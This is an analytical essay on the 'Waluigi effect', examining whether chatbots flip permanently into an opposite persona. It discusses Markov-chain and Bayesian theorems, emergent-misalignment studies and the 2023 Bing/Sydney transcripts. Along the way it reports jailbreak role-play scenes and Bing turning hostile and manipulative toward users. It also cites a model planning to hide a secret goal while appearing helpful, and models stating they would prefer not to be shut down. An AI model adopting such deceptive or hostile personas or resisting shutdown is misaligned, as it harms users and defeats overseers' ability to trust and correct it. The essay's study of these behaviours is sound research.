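A context window that drops old good acts also drops old bad ones. This makes no difference in Shlomi's example, because the exposed character writes a new B on every turn, so the window always contains one. But that behavior is an assumption about the character and doesn't follow from the window's limited memory.

Suppose the window is still ten turns, but the character is Hebbar's original one, which writes A or B with equal probability both before and after exposure. After a B, the rule-follower's probability is zero for as long as that B or a later one remains in the window. The chatbot now writes A or B with equal probability on every turn, so it will eventually write ten As in a row, which takes 2,046 turns on average. The window then contains only As, and the opposite character's probability returns to 1/1025.

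This chatbot takes 2,050 turns to flip and 2,046 to return, so over a long enough conversation it spends about half its time in each condition. Its rule-follower never breaks a rule, which was enough to make a flip permanent when the window was unlimited. A short window makes both the flip and the return inevitable.

Nardo noted in the *Remarks* that a longer window makes such states harder to leave, because more evidence makes the model's predictions more certain. That holds for good behaviour too. With a 100-turn window, Hebbar's character would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ turns to flip from a clean record and about as long to return. One reader pointed out that forgetting also makes the return a more common kind of story. While the chatbot's fall is still in the window, the model has to continue a plot in which a good character goes bad and then good again. Once the fall has left the window,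 the plot needs only a bad character who reforms.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) treats each possible content of the context window as one state of a Markov chain, an idea it credits to an earlier high-level discussion by Nardo. The paper proves that the chain has a single long-run distribution, which does not depend on the starting prompt. No token has a probability of exactly zero, so the model can get from any full window to any other. Given unlimited time, a chatbot writing to itself will therefore pass through every possible window again and again, including both flipped and well-behaved ones, so neither a flip nor good behaviour is strictly permanent.

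The theorem's guarantee depends on unlimited time, which no real conversation has. The theorem also bounds how fast the influence of the chain's starting point fades, but that speed depends on the probability of the least likely passage from one full window to another, which is extremely small for a real model. Zekri and colleagues also trained a tiny model on strings of 0s and 1s, with a window of three digits, which gives a chain of only fourteen states. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the chain needed about 300 steps to reach its long-run distribution. At a temperature of 2, which flattens the probabilities, it needed 30. At 0.2, which exaggerates the differences between them, it had not reached that distribution after a million steps. Even a chain this small can stay put for longer than anyone would watch, although it must eventually leave.

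### When the user pushes

The fair game fails most clearly when the user's own messages are evidence for the opposite character. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about how much text the flip takes in this case. They cite Nardo's essay as one source of the idea that a model is a superposition of personas. In their framework, the model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight w (which they call α) and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − w. Each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a given kind of behaviour.

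Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight w is above zero.
- The ill-behaved component's average score is at or below some negative number γ, whatever text comes before.
- The components stay distinguishable. When the ill-behaved component is writing, each new sentence favours it over the other by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is.

Then for any margin d, however small, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + d. The theorem guarantees one with a length of

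[ln(1/w) + ln(1/d) + ln 4] / β sentences.

This follows from the same Bayesian arithmetic as before. Each sentence that the ill-behaved component is much more likely to write multiplies that component's odds by about e^β, so even if it starts with a tiny weight, it soon catches up.

Reducing w does little to stop a determined user, because w appears only inside a logarithm. If training makes the ill-behaved component a thousand times less likely, the prompt length that guarantees a flip grows by only 6.9 / β sentences. But in a conversation where the user isn't trying to cause a flip, the same training would make one a thousand times rarer.

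Wolf and colleagues estimated that, for models in Meta's LLaMA family, β is between 5 and 20 and ln(1/w) is between 18 and 30, which means a starting weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With a margin of 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. These figures are rough because nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model. As a stand-in, the researchers used a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly.

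They also found that β was about five times larger for a chat model than for the same model before post-training. They conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If so, the two effects would work against each other. Leaving aside the margin, a fivefold rise in β cancels the benefit of cutting w from one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

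The theorem does not quite cover Nardo's pretender. Its second assumption requires the ill-behaved component to score badly on average after any text, and a character who keeps the rules nine turns out of ten does not meet this requirement. Wolf and colleagues describe a component that misbehaves openly but has very little weight.

It is also unclear what w refers to in a real model. Nardo pointed out in the *Remarks* that the same predictions can be split into characters in many ways, including trivially as a single character with a weight of 1. Any model can therefore be split into a better and a worse half, so the split alone proves nothing. The theorem's substantive assumption is that the halves stay distinguishable, and Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how far real models divide this way to future work.

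Another theorem in the same paper covers conversations, in which the model's replies become part of the text. It needs extra assumptions, including that the well-behaved component is always less likely than the other to write a bad sentence. Early in the conversation, the replies probably come from the well-behaved component, and each is evidence in its favour. To be sure of success, the user has to outweigh this evidence with extra text in proportion to what the model has written. For agreeableness, one trait that Wolf and colleagues measured, this came to roughly one and a half extra sentences for each sentence the model wrote. Good behaviour therefore counts as evidence in this framework, contrary to what (c) requires.

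Both theorems guarantee that the *next* sentence will be bad on average. Neither covers what the model does after the user stops pushing.

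## Why should the hidden character be the assistant's opposite?

The arithmetic so far has included the opposite character by assumption, with some starting weight. But a chatbot's next line could come from many characters, most of whom are neither the assistant nor its opposite. A deviant act points to the opposite character only if that character had more weight beforehand than the others who might have written the same line. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives three reasons to expect this, though Nardo regards them as one explanation put in three ways.

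### Rules, signs and villains

The first reason is that people tend to write rules down in places where somebody breaks them. A forum notice forbidding talk of pink elephants leads readers to expect such talk there, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that there are gangs. A model trained on such text would learn that rules and violations occur together, and would extend the pattern to rules it had never seen, such as a ban on croissants. Leaving fiction out of the training data, an idea one reader raised, wouldn't remove this part of the problem, since forum notices and laws aren't fiction.

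The second reason is that once a prompt or a round of training has picked out the rule-follower, describing its opposite takes only a few more bits. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits with a number for each. For example, ChatGPT scores +0.8 for politeness, −0.7 for racism and +0.3 for being smart. Nearly all of a character's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, comes from defining traits like politeness, because the numbers are short. The opposite character has the same traits with the signs reversed, so the traits don't need to be defined again.

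The assistant's full opposite is simpler to describe than a character that reverses only one of its traits. Suppose the assistant has 32 traits. "Reverse everything" is one short instruction, while "reverse trait 17" needs another 5 bits to pick out the trait, which makes a character with that one flaw 32 times less probable. But Nardo prefers to measure complexity by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives a character, which depends on the model's training text. People with a single failing are far more common in print than people who are someone else's opposite in every respect. A complete reversal would also turn "smart" into "stupid", and a stupid character would be bad at pretending to be the assistant.

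The third reason is that stories pair heroes with inverted villains. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, live simply and want a family, while Cruella De Vil hates dogs and wants money and fur. Someone who knew only the couple could roughly guess her character. But Cruella is a separate person, so the pattern makes it likely that an opposite will appear, not that Roger is secretly Cruella. The plot device "Evil All Along", listed in the forum's wiki entry *Waluigi effect*, fits the argument better because it involves a character who seemed good but was bad from the start.

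These reasons don't all imply the same rival. The first implies a rebel, whom Nardo describes as a criminal version of the rule-follower more than an evil one. A Bob who joins the breakfast rebellion may be honest and kind about everything except croissants, and would still help Alice with her tax return, whereas a Bob with every trait reversed would sabotage it. Anyone worried about what a flipped chatbot might do needs to know which to expect.

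### Other reasons to break a rule

Suppose Bob praises a croissant. He may have slipped or misread the question. He may be playing a role because Alice asked him to write an advertisement for a bakery. He may hate most French breakfasts but like croissants. Or he may be the opposite character and have been pretending all along.

The earlier calculations used a single slip rate to cover everything a sincere Bob might do. Those cases need separating because they lead to different next lines. When there were only two possible characters, one deviant act raised the opposite's probability from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. The table keeps the opposite's starting weight and chance of deviating, and adds two other explanations, with weights invented for illustration.

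| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of praising a croissant | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere Bob, who slips or misreads the question | 92% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Sincere Bob, who takes the question as a request to play a role | 2% | 20% | 37% |
| Bob with one weakness, for croissants | 5% | 10% | 46% |
| Opposite character | 1% | 10% | 9% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the sum of all four products. The opposite now reaches 9 per cent instead of 50. It is still five times less likely than the Bob with one weakness, as it was before the act, because both were equally likely to praise a croissant. An act can't raise the opposite's odds against a character who was just as likely to commit it. If we made the Bob with one weakness 32 times rarer than the opposite, as description length alone would imply, the opposite would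 still reach only about 17 per cent, because the requested role explains the act so well.

A second deviant act can be much stronger evidence that Bob is the opposite character if it breaks a rule unrelated to the first. Suppose that nobody has asked Bob to play a role this time, and that the Bob with one weakness behaves as well as the sincere Bob on every other subject. If Bob praises another croissant, the probability that he is the opposite character rises to about 17 per cent, and the probability that he has only the one weakness rises to about 83 per cent. If he breaks an unrelated rule instead, the probability that he is the opposite character rises to 91 per cent.

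The first deviation is still harmful. In the table, the combined figure for the two sincere Bobs falls from 94 per cent to 45, so claim (b), the sharp shift, holds in a weaker form. The chatbot has become much less reliable about croissants, but it has not become Bob's opposite.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) applies the same caution in its measurements. A language model grades how strongly a reply expresses a persona's counterpart, from 0 to 4. The grader must not treat the absence of the first persona as evidence for its counterpart, and one isolated or ambiguous cue, such as Bob's first croissant, earns only a 1.

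### Villains who reform

If a model learns its characters from fiction, it also learns about characters who return to being good. Zachary Witten, the reader who objected that good characters sometimes pretend to be bad, mentioned Captain Renault, the cynical police chief in *Casablanca*, and Da Shi, the gruff detective in *The Three-Body Problem*. Another reader cited TV Tropes, a website that catalogues plot devices. It has entries for villains who turn good ("Heel-Face Turn") and apparent villains who prove to be good people under brainwashing ("Deprogram"), both staples of superhero comics.

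Nardo replied that such double agents have little weight and would still give out forbidden information. Nardo's example was Chad McCool, a character invented for a jailbreak. Chad is himself a mixture of versions, some working for the rebellion and some for the tyranny, and he still gave out material that OpenAI had tried hard to filter.

This reply shifts the question from who is speaking to what the chatbot reveals, which is reasonable if the worry is forbidden information. It gives less support to claim (c), that the flip is permanent, because that claim is about later turns, after the rebels have left the scene. A double agent breaks the rules to keep his cover, so he would have no reason to go on breaking them then, while a real rebel still would.

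A reader called Eschaton defended the asymmetry differently, arguing that in fiction a character who behaves well is more likely to prove deceitful or turn into a villain than an antagonist is to turn good. The reader who imagined the rule-follower's probability levelling off at 80 per cent similarly guessed that a single villainous line would raise the opposite's probability to 95 per cent, and that the way back would need a rarer plot, in which someone goes from good to bad to good.

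Even if they are right, the flipped state is an attractor rather than an absorbing state, because the chatbot can still leave it. If a chatbot flips with probability f per turn and returns with probability r, it spends a fraction f / (f + r) of its turns flipped in the long run. If flips are ten times as likely as returns, that fraction is 91 per cent, but every flip still eventually ends. Counting plots is also a poor way to estimate r. In stories that begin with a good character, returns can't outnumber falls, because a character has to fall before returning. The relevant figure is the share of fallen characters who return, which nobody in the discussion estimated.

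One reader noted that writers who plan a twist usually leave subtle clues, so a long stretch of text without any should count against a hidden villain. Marks and colleagues describe a kind of story to which this doesn't apply. In a plot like *Breaking Bad*, the assistant is truly helpful at first and events corrupt it later. In one like *The Manchurian Candidate*, the assistant is a sleeper agent without knowing it. Marks and colleagues attribute the turn to the narrative and not to the character's psychology. The assistant's early sincerity is real in these stories but doesn't prevent the turn, and the deviant act doesn't reveal a hidden opposite.

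### A theorem about counterweights

Lee and colleagues reach an opposing character without any appeal to stories. They model a network at one fixed moment, as it chooses among a finite set of outcomes such as the possible next tokens. Each component i is a probability distribution Pᵢ with a weight βᵢ, the weights sum to 1, and the network's own distribution is

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

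where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This averages the logarithms of the probabilities, as Nardo's essay does, whereas the persona mixture averages the probabilities themselves. Lee and colleagues set the second kind of average aside because, by their measure of welfare, joining such a mixture can never benefit every component. They compare it to drawing one component by lot and letting it dictate, which is also how the fair game described earlier works. Their theorem therefore doesn't carry over directly to the persona mixture.

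The definition of opposition uses vᵢ(o), which is log Pᵢ(o) minus its average under P. This value is high for outcomes that component i makes likely and low for those it makes unlikely. Two components oppose each other if the average of vᵢ(o) × vⱼ(o) under P is negative, so that one tends to make likely what the other makes unlikely.

Suppose someone raises the weight of the good component by δ, while the network's overall behaviour can change by no more than a small amount b. To a first approximation, the good component alone would shift the behaviour by δ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ measures how strong its preferences are. If δ‖v‖ is more than b, then to offset the excess, either an opposing component must gain weight or a component that leans the same way as the good one must lose some.

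For example, let ‖v‖ be 1, and suppose there is an exact opposite and a third component with no preferences. If the good component's weight rises by 0.10 and b is 0.03, the opposite's weight must rise by at least 0.07. The third component's weight falls by the combined gain, which is at least 0.17.

Lee and colleagues also describe a special case with only one opposing component, in which no other component loses weight. As stated, this case cannot occur. The weights must sum to 1, so if the good component gains weight and no other component loses any, the opposing one must shrink, and the behaviour then changes by more than b. The general inequality does not have this problem because it allows neutral components to shrink, as in the example.

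The proof depends mainly on the limit b. This limit has a basis in practice, since developers often penalise a model during fine-tuning for straying far from its earlier behaviour. But the purpose of post-training is to change behaviour, and once b exceeds δ‖v‖ the theorem requires no counterweight. The limit also doesn't create an opposing component. If none exists, the limit just forces components on the good side to lose weight.

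A second theorem in the paper shows that, for the same small change in the network's behaviour, bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it makes bad outcomes rarer than strengthening the good component alone does. Lee and colleagues thus treat the opposite as something a developer can suppress after it appears, which fits poorly with the idea that bringing out a waluigi is always a mistake.

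### Does post-training remove the pretender?

Nardo's claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't remove characters that only pretend to be good started the longest argument in the essay's comments. One reader restated it with a third character, Bowser, the open villain of the Mario games. Suppose that Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser are equally likely to be the character speaking. Human raters mark Bowser down until he no longer appears, but they can't tell Waluigi from Luigi. The chance that Waluigi is speaking therefore rises from 33 to 50 per cent, even though he is still no more likely than Luigi.

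A reader called cfoster0 objected that it isn't enough that a pretender *would* earn good marks. A character who behaves like Luigi until some cue and then rants about toaster ovens would earn them too, and nobody worries about him. If a character never produces text during training that differs from Luigi's, nothing in training would strengthen him relative to Luigi. cfoster0 asked Nardo to explain what would cause training to favor the pretender.

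Nardo imagined a thousand characters, some of whom a trainer kills for behaving badly while the rest watch and learn to deceive. Nardo added that readers could probably ignore this picture if nobody could restate it in terms of how deep learning works. Roman Leventov replied that a network has a single probability distribution over who is speaking, perhaps 99 per cent Luigi and 1 per cent Waluigi, rather than a population of characters, and that each training step adjusts those probabilities slightly.

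Another reader proposed a mechanism. Suppose a circuit in the network produces good behaviour when some internal quantity X is positive and the opposite when X is negative, and X happens to be positive throughout training. Every reward for good behaviour then strengthens the whole circuit, including the half that produces the opposite behaviour, which nobody has seen. The reader had verified parts of this. An agent trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value, and some neurons in the small model GPT-2, which normally take only slightly negative values, turned positive under the right prompt. But an objection came up in the same exchange: the agent had only become incompetent, whereas the opposite of balancing a pole would be skilfully knocking it over. The reader had not yet found a circuit that did the equivalent.

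The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bowser's removal is enough to show that feedback can't eliminate a pretender whose replies never differ from the rule-follower's, and cfoster0's objection doesn't change that. Nardo also believed that feedback might be making chatbots worse, but that claim lacks a mechanism. As evidence, Nardo cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models with more of this training more often stated, for example, that they would prefer not to be shut down. A critic pointed out that Bing Chat, Nardo's main example, was rumoured to have had little or no such training. If so, the training can't have caused its hostility.

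### Emergent misalignment

Marks and colleagues review several later experiments that test whether one kind of bad behaviour brings others with it. In the best known, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security holes in response to simple programming tasks. Afterwards, its replies in conversations unrelated to code included stated desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A character with one flaw would write bad code but otherwise be pleasant, so the breadth of the change supports something like the opposite character Nardo describes.

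Marks and colleagues explain it much as Nardo would, by asking what sort of person would write insecure code unprompted, but they give several possible answers. The person might be malicious, trying to sabotage users, or just sarcastic. The explanation also predicts that context should matter, and it does. When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. The insecure-code request matches the requested role in the table above, with a real model in place of Bob.

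Another experiment by Betley and colleagues bears on whether opposite characters lie close together inside a model. They trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it behaved like the evil one. This is the closest thing to a waluigi in this research, since after training on a good character, a prompt could bring out its evil counterpart. But the films had already linked the two characters, and most assistants have no famous evil counterpart.

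Chen and colleagues found that traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy" correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, and that training or a prompt can push the model either way along them. This resembles Nardo's idea that a trait can be complicated to describe but simple to reverse. But each direction covers one trait, so a push towards "evil" need not make a model stupid or rude. Since prompts and training act on the same directions, a conversation might produce some of the effects that Betley and colleagues produced by training, although their model saw many examples and Nardo's argument allows only one line of dialogue.

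The bad character that emerges also looks more like a stock figure than a mirror image of the assistant. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the standard goal of runaway AIs in thought experiments. It then planned to stay helpful while hiding the goal, and gave a harmless answer. That makes the character a pretender in Nardo's sense, but a goal of making paperclips isn't the opposite of being helpful. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the main dimension along which personas differ inside several models tracks how close the model is to its usual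 assistant character, rather than running from good to evil.

Claim (a), that training a trait makes its opposite easier to elicit, fits worst with a result from Tice and colleagues (2026), whose work Marks and colleagues also review. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. If good examples mainly strengthened a hidden opposite, we might have expected some bad behavior to show. But Tice and colleagues measured how the assistant behaves, and a character that pretends to be good until it is cued would also behave well.

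## Did the chatbots of 2023 flip and stay flipped?

Nardo's evidence that a flip is permanent came from one product in its first few weeks. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing and opened it to a small group of testers. The chatbot used an OpenAI language model and could search the web and summarise the results. Many testers used its code name, Sydney, for the moody character that sometimes replaced the helpful one.

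Nardo relied on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a list that the LessWrong user evhub had compiled, and reported never seeing the chatbot turn friendly again. The list consists of striking cases for which testers had posted screenshots. Evhub couldn't be certain that all the cases were real but thought they were, partly because they shared traits, such as repetition, that a person would find hard to fake.

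### The Avatar conversation

Nardo singled out a conversation about cinema showtimes, much of which Willison (2023) reproduces in *Bing*. A tester asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that it wasn't out until December 2022, and then correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the tester pointed out the contradiction, Bing apologised but insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the tester's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus.

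Bing began with a mistake that a sincere assistant could also make and defend. Its replies then went from apologetic to stubborn to rude, with no single line at which the persona collapsed. The first openly hostile line, "You are wasting my time and yours", came no earlier than its eighth reply. Willison found the tone aggressive but also "sort of friendly and helpful".

Bing sent four more replies, all hostile, each after a message in which the tester was still discussing the quarrel. In the last, Bing offered three choices: apologise, let it help with something else, or start a new conversation with a better attitude. The chat window showed a button for the second choice. The published conversation ends there, so we don't know whether pressing the button would have restored the assistant character. One reader of *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* objected that the tester had never tried to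 steer Bing back to ordinary help.

Four replies are also too few to show that the change was permanent. A chatbot with a 20 per cent chance of returning on each turn would stay hostile for four turns about 41 per cent of the time. Even if we ignore the quarrelling and the way the example was chosen, we can only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of return was below about 53 per cent per turn.

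### Kevin Roose's two hours

A much longer transcript had been public for about two weeks when Nardo's essay appeared. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* told The Ringer (2023) that his Valentine's Day conversation with Bing lasted about two hours and ran to about 10,000 words. His column, republished by the NZ Herald, and Mowshowitz's commentary on the transcript in *AI #1* show where the tone changed.

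Bing began the conversation in the assistant character, giving its name and politely declining to reveal its code name or instructions. Roose then asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's idea of the part of the mind that a person hides. Bing wrote that if it had one, it would be tired of its rules and want to be free. When Roose asked what it would do, Bing listed destructive acts, but the list vanished and a stock apology replaced it. Bing refused to repeat the list, then supplied one when Roose made the question more hypothetical. When he pushed further, another answer vanished.

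At this point Bing turned hostile. It called Roose pushy and manipulative and asked him to end the conversation. All Roose did was switch to gentler questions, and Bing was soon friendly and talkative again. Nardo reported never seeing this kind of change.

About an hour in, after Roose asked for a secret, Bing wrote that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with him. For much of the next hour it kept returning to this subject, even when he tried to change it, and insisted that he didn't love his wife. When Roose then asked for help buying a rake, Bing gave him advice and links, as a search assistant should, but by the last exchange it was asking for his love again.

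After most of an hour as Sydney, Bing therefore acted as the assistant again for at least one full reply, the one about the rake. It went back to being Sydney later that evening, though Roose's column doesn't give the number of replies in between.

Nardo could reasonably reply that a lovesick character would also help with a rake, and that the relapse suggests Sydney had never left. But if we can't tell from ordinary replies which character is speaking, we could never confirm from transcripts that the assistant had gone for good. The relapse does show that one helpful reply didn't cancel the effect of an hour of declarations. Over the whole evening, Sydney looks more like an attractor than an absorbing state.

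It is also unclear when the flip happened. Mowshowitz read the first answer about the shadow self as a good response to the question. On that reading, the chatbot was playing a role that Roose had requested. The later friendly stretch counts as a possible return only if the flip came with that first answer. If the flip came with the declaration of love, the only possible return is the exchange about the rake.

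### Sydney reverting to Bing

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, had the opposite problem from Roose. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Thompson described having to learn how to bring Sydney out and then work around rules that kept returning the chatbot to Bing, the helpful character. The model seemed to give the most weight to its latest answer, so Sydney was much more likely to revert to Bing after an answer made up of search results.

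A reader of Nardo's essay likewise called the Bing examples "a mixed bag", because Bing sometimes went back to being a fairly normal assistant and needed coaxing to become Sydney again. The reader's example was an apology for not knowing how to discuss the topic. A message with the same wording replaced Bing's deleted list in Roose's conversation, and Roose attributed such deletions to a safety filter, so some apparent returns may have come from a filter rather than the model. But a stock message wouldn't explain the reader's report that these conversations did eventually become normal again.

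### What people chose to share

A tester is more likely to post a conversation that ends in a threat than one that ends in ordinary advice. Suppose that 1,000 conversations turn hostile and 800 of them later return to normal. If testers post one in ten of those that stay hostile and one in 200 of those that return to normal, the public sees 20 that stayed hostile and 4 that returned. About 83 per cent of the published conversations stay hostile, although 80 per cent of all the hostile conversations returned to normal. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Microsoft had the real ones.

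Published examples also led people to try for similar conversations. Roose told The Ringer that he started his after seeing screenshots of people testing the chatbot's limits, and he acknowledged in his column that he pushed it out of its comfort zone. Thompson tried to reproduce other people's stories with the same prompts. This never seemed to work, though he wondered whether Bing was being updated. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the vast majority of conversations were shorter and more focused than his.

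Not every user was trying to provoke Bing. The *Avatar* tester only wanted a showtime, but kept arguing, as other users did. In a long conversation with the Associated Press that Mowshowitz quotes, Bing grew more hostile as the reporter asked it to explain itself, and eventually compared the reporter to Hitler. The AP described the conversation but didn't publish the full transcript, so readers couldn't check whether Bing ever calmed down.

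Even Microsoft may not have known how common such behaviour was. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year without complaints of this type. Gwern, a writer on AI, pointed to reports of Sydney misbehaving in November 2022 from users who seemed to be Indian. The first version of Sydney had also used a different language model.

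### An unknown model

In a comment below *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern guessed that Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4 and hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that had shaped ChatGPT. Gwern later marked this guess as confirmed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to release the technology without more training.

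If Gwern was right, Bing Chat was close to a raw text predictor. This suits Nardo's theory in one way, since the theory describes a predictor continuing a story. But Nardo's conclusion about alignment concerned chatbots with full post-training, and Bing is a poor guide to those.

Bing's searches are a further complication because they put other people's text into the conversation. When a student, Marvin von Hagen, asked what Bing knew about him, it searched the web, found that he had posted its confidential rules, and wrote that those rules mattered more than not harming him. The search results gave the mixture described earlier evidence that neither the user nor the chatbot had written.

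Gwern noticed that Sydney tended to repeat itself, which is typical of models with little post-training. In the *Avatar* conversation, Bing told the tester "You have not been a good user" in three consecutive replies. A model that copies its own recent phrasing will stay hostile after a hostile reply, just as it would stay on any other subject. This could produce a long hostile stretch without a hidden character, and we can't tell from the screenshots which explanation is right.

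### Microsoft's limits on conversation length

Microsoft responded by shortening the conversations. *Bing Unbound*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a week and a half into the public test, Microsoft said long sessions confuse the model. Microsoft limited users to five messages per session and 50 sessions a day, and soon raised these limits to six and 60. Mowshowitz gives the first daily limit as 50 messages, which would be much stricter.

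Scott had already suggested that the length and range of Roose's conversation might have contributed to the odd replies. He added that the further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality (also reported in *Fortune* by Mollman, 2023). Scott was describing gradual drift under pressure, whereas Nardo described a collapse caused by a single line.

The limit would have ended the *Avatar* tester's conversation before Bing became openly rude, and Roose's before the declaration of love. One of Nardo's readers noted that the limit regularly restarts the chatbot as the rule-follower, which helps whether a flip is permanent or only slow to wear off. Its success therefore wouldn't tell us which theory was right. The limit also made the question harder to study, because a chatbot that flipped on its third reply had only two or three more in which to recover.

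### ChatGPT after role play

Several readers of Nardo's essay tried to flip ChatGPT and reported that it didn't stay flipped. One of them, mentioned earlier, got a single harmful answer before the assistant character returned. Another used Nardo's scene of a prisoner freed by rebels. ChatGPT began to give the forbidden instructions in character, but before the end of the same reply it warned that the act was illegal and said it couldn't condone it. When the reader continued the story and asked for something else forbidden, ChatGPT refused in its usual voice.

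A third reader got a full answer from the same scene, but ChatGPT switched back "immediately" at the next question. In this reader's experience, it returned to its default behaviour unless the user kept correcting it. The reader's explanation was that the model's general predictions about how such texts continue can conflict with the local pattern of the current text. Post-training shifts the general predictions towards the assistant, so it takes carefully written text to make the model leave that character even briefly. The same reader had a chat model write a long chronicle about a fictional AI. The AI often took over the world by force, but about half the time it became benevolent at around the thirtieth event.

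Nardo gave two explanations. One was that the second reader's story was unconvincing because it tested the prisoner's loyalty twice on the same page, which ordinary fiction rarely does, so the model stopped treating it as fiction, whereas Nardo's own version had worked. The other was that post-training had given ChatGPT a circuit that detects "naughty questions" and triggers another that makes it "break character and reset". Nardo's reply offered no evidence of these circuits, and readers asked whether anyone had found them.

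The second answer considerably weakens claim (c), that the flip is permanent. If post-training installs a reset, a flipped chatbot can return to the assistant character, and the next forbidden request may trigger the reset. Claim (c) would then apply at most to models without a reset, which may include Bing Chat, or to users who know how to avoid triggering it.

These reports are no more systematic than the Bing screenshots. They come from a few attempts by people who were arguing about the essay, and the first reader admitted not testing rigorously. The conversations also began with a role that the user had asked ChatGPT to play, and dropping a requested role may be easier than recovering from an unplanned quarrel. Still, one good counterexample would refute the claim that the chatbot *never* returns.

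### What a fair test would have needed

One reader asked Nardo to register predictions before testing various models blind, with and without fine-tuning. A fair test of whether flips were permanent would also have needed conversations that weren't chosen for being dramatic. The testers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a deviant act or a return, and give the transcripts to graders who didn't know which result the theory predicted.

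After each deviation, the user would have to stop pressing and make a long, fixed series of ordinary requests, like Roose's request for a rake. The series should also include occasional chances to break the rules again, because a pretender could answer the ordinary requests well. As in a test of claim (b), the testers would have to run the same series on a copy of the conversation without the deviant line. They would also have to turn off filters and web searches.

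The test would also have to be long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of return is below 1 per cent per turn, testers would need about 300 follow-up turns without a return, preferably spread over many conversations. Outsiders couldn't do this with Bing Chat in March 2023, because Microsoft controlled the model and ended each session after a handful of messages. As one reader remarked about ChatGPT, meaningful tests would have to wait until developers openly released powerful models with this kind of post-training.

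## Do language models update on context as the argument assumes?

All the arithmetic so far assumes that a language model updates on the text in its context window roughly according to Bayes' rule. Researchers have checked this assumption using the many post-trained models that developers have released since 2023 and that outsiders can run and inspect.

The idea is older than Nardo's essay. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the network. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this is an implicit form of Bayesian inference. During pretraining, the model learns a stock of hidden "concepts", any of which could have produced a given text, and the prompt is then evidence about which concept is at work. With x for the context, y for the next words and c for a concept,

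P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the concepts. If the concepts are characters, this is the persona mixture, and P(c | x) is a character's current weight.

### The persona questionnaires

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's belief in a character follows a formula of this kind. It used questionnaires for five personas that post-training discourages: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian manipulator, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is Yes to half and No to the rest, so a model can't match the persona by always answering Yes.

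The researchers filled the context with up to 128 of these questions, each with the persona's answer, formatted as earlier turns of a chat. They then asked a new question and recorded the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer, averaging over 100 random sequences of questions. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment on two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

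They also pushed the model towards the persona from inside, by activation steering. This means finding the average difference in the network's internal activity between two contrasting sets of texts, and adding a multiple of that difference while the model runs. Their formula covers both kinds of influence:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

- m is the strength of the steering, and a is how far one unit of it moves the log-odds. Steering adds the same amount whatever the context contains, so it works like a change in the starting odds.
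- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. In the earlier notation it is ln(w / (1 − w)), and it is negative for a persona that starts with a low weight.
- N is the number of examples, and γ is the amount of evidence that the first one provides.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose value. If α were 0, every example would add γ, as in the earlier calculations with constant q and ε. If α is between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before.

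The probability of the persona's answer is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The table shows how this probability grows without steering, using invented values of b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5.

| Examples in the context | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −4.5 | 1% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% |
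| 64 | 6 | 99.8% |

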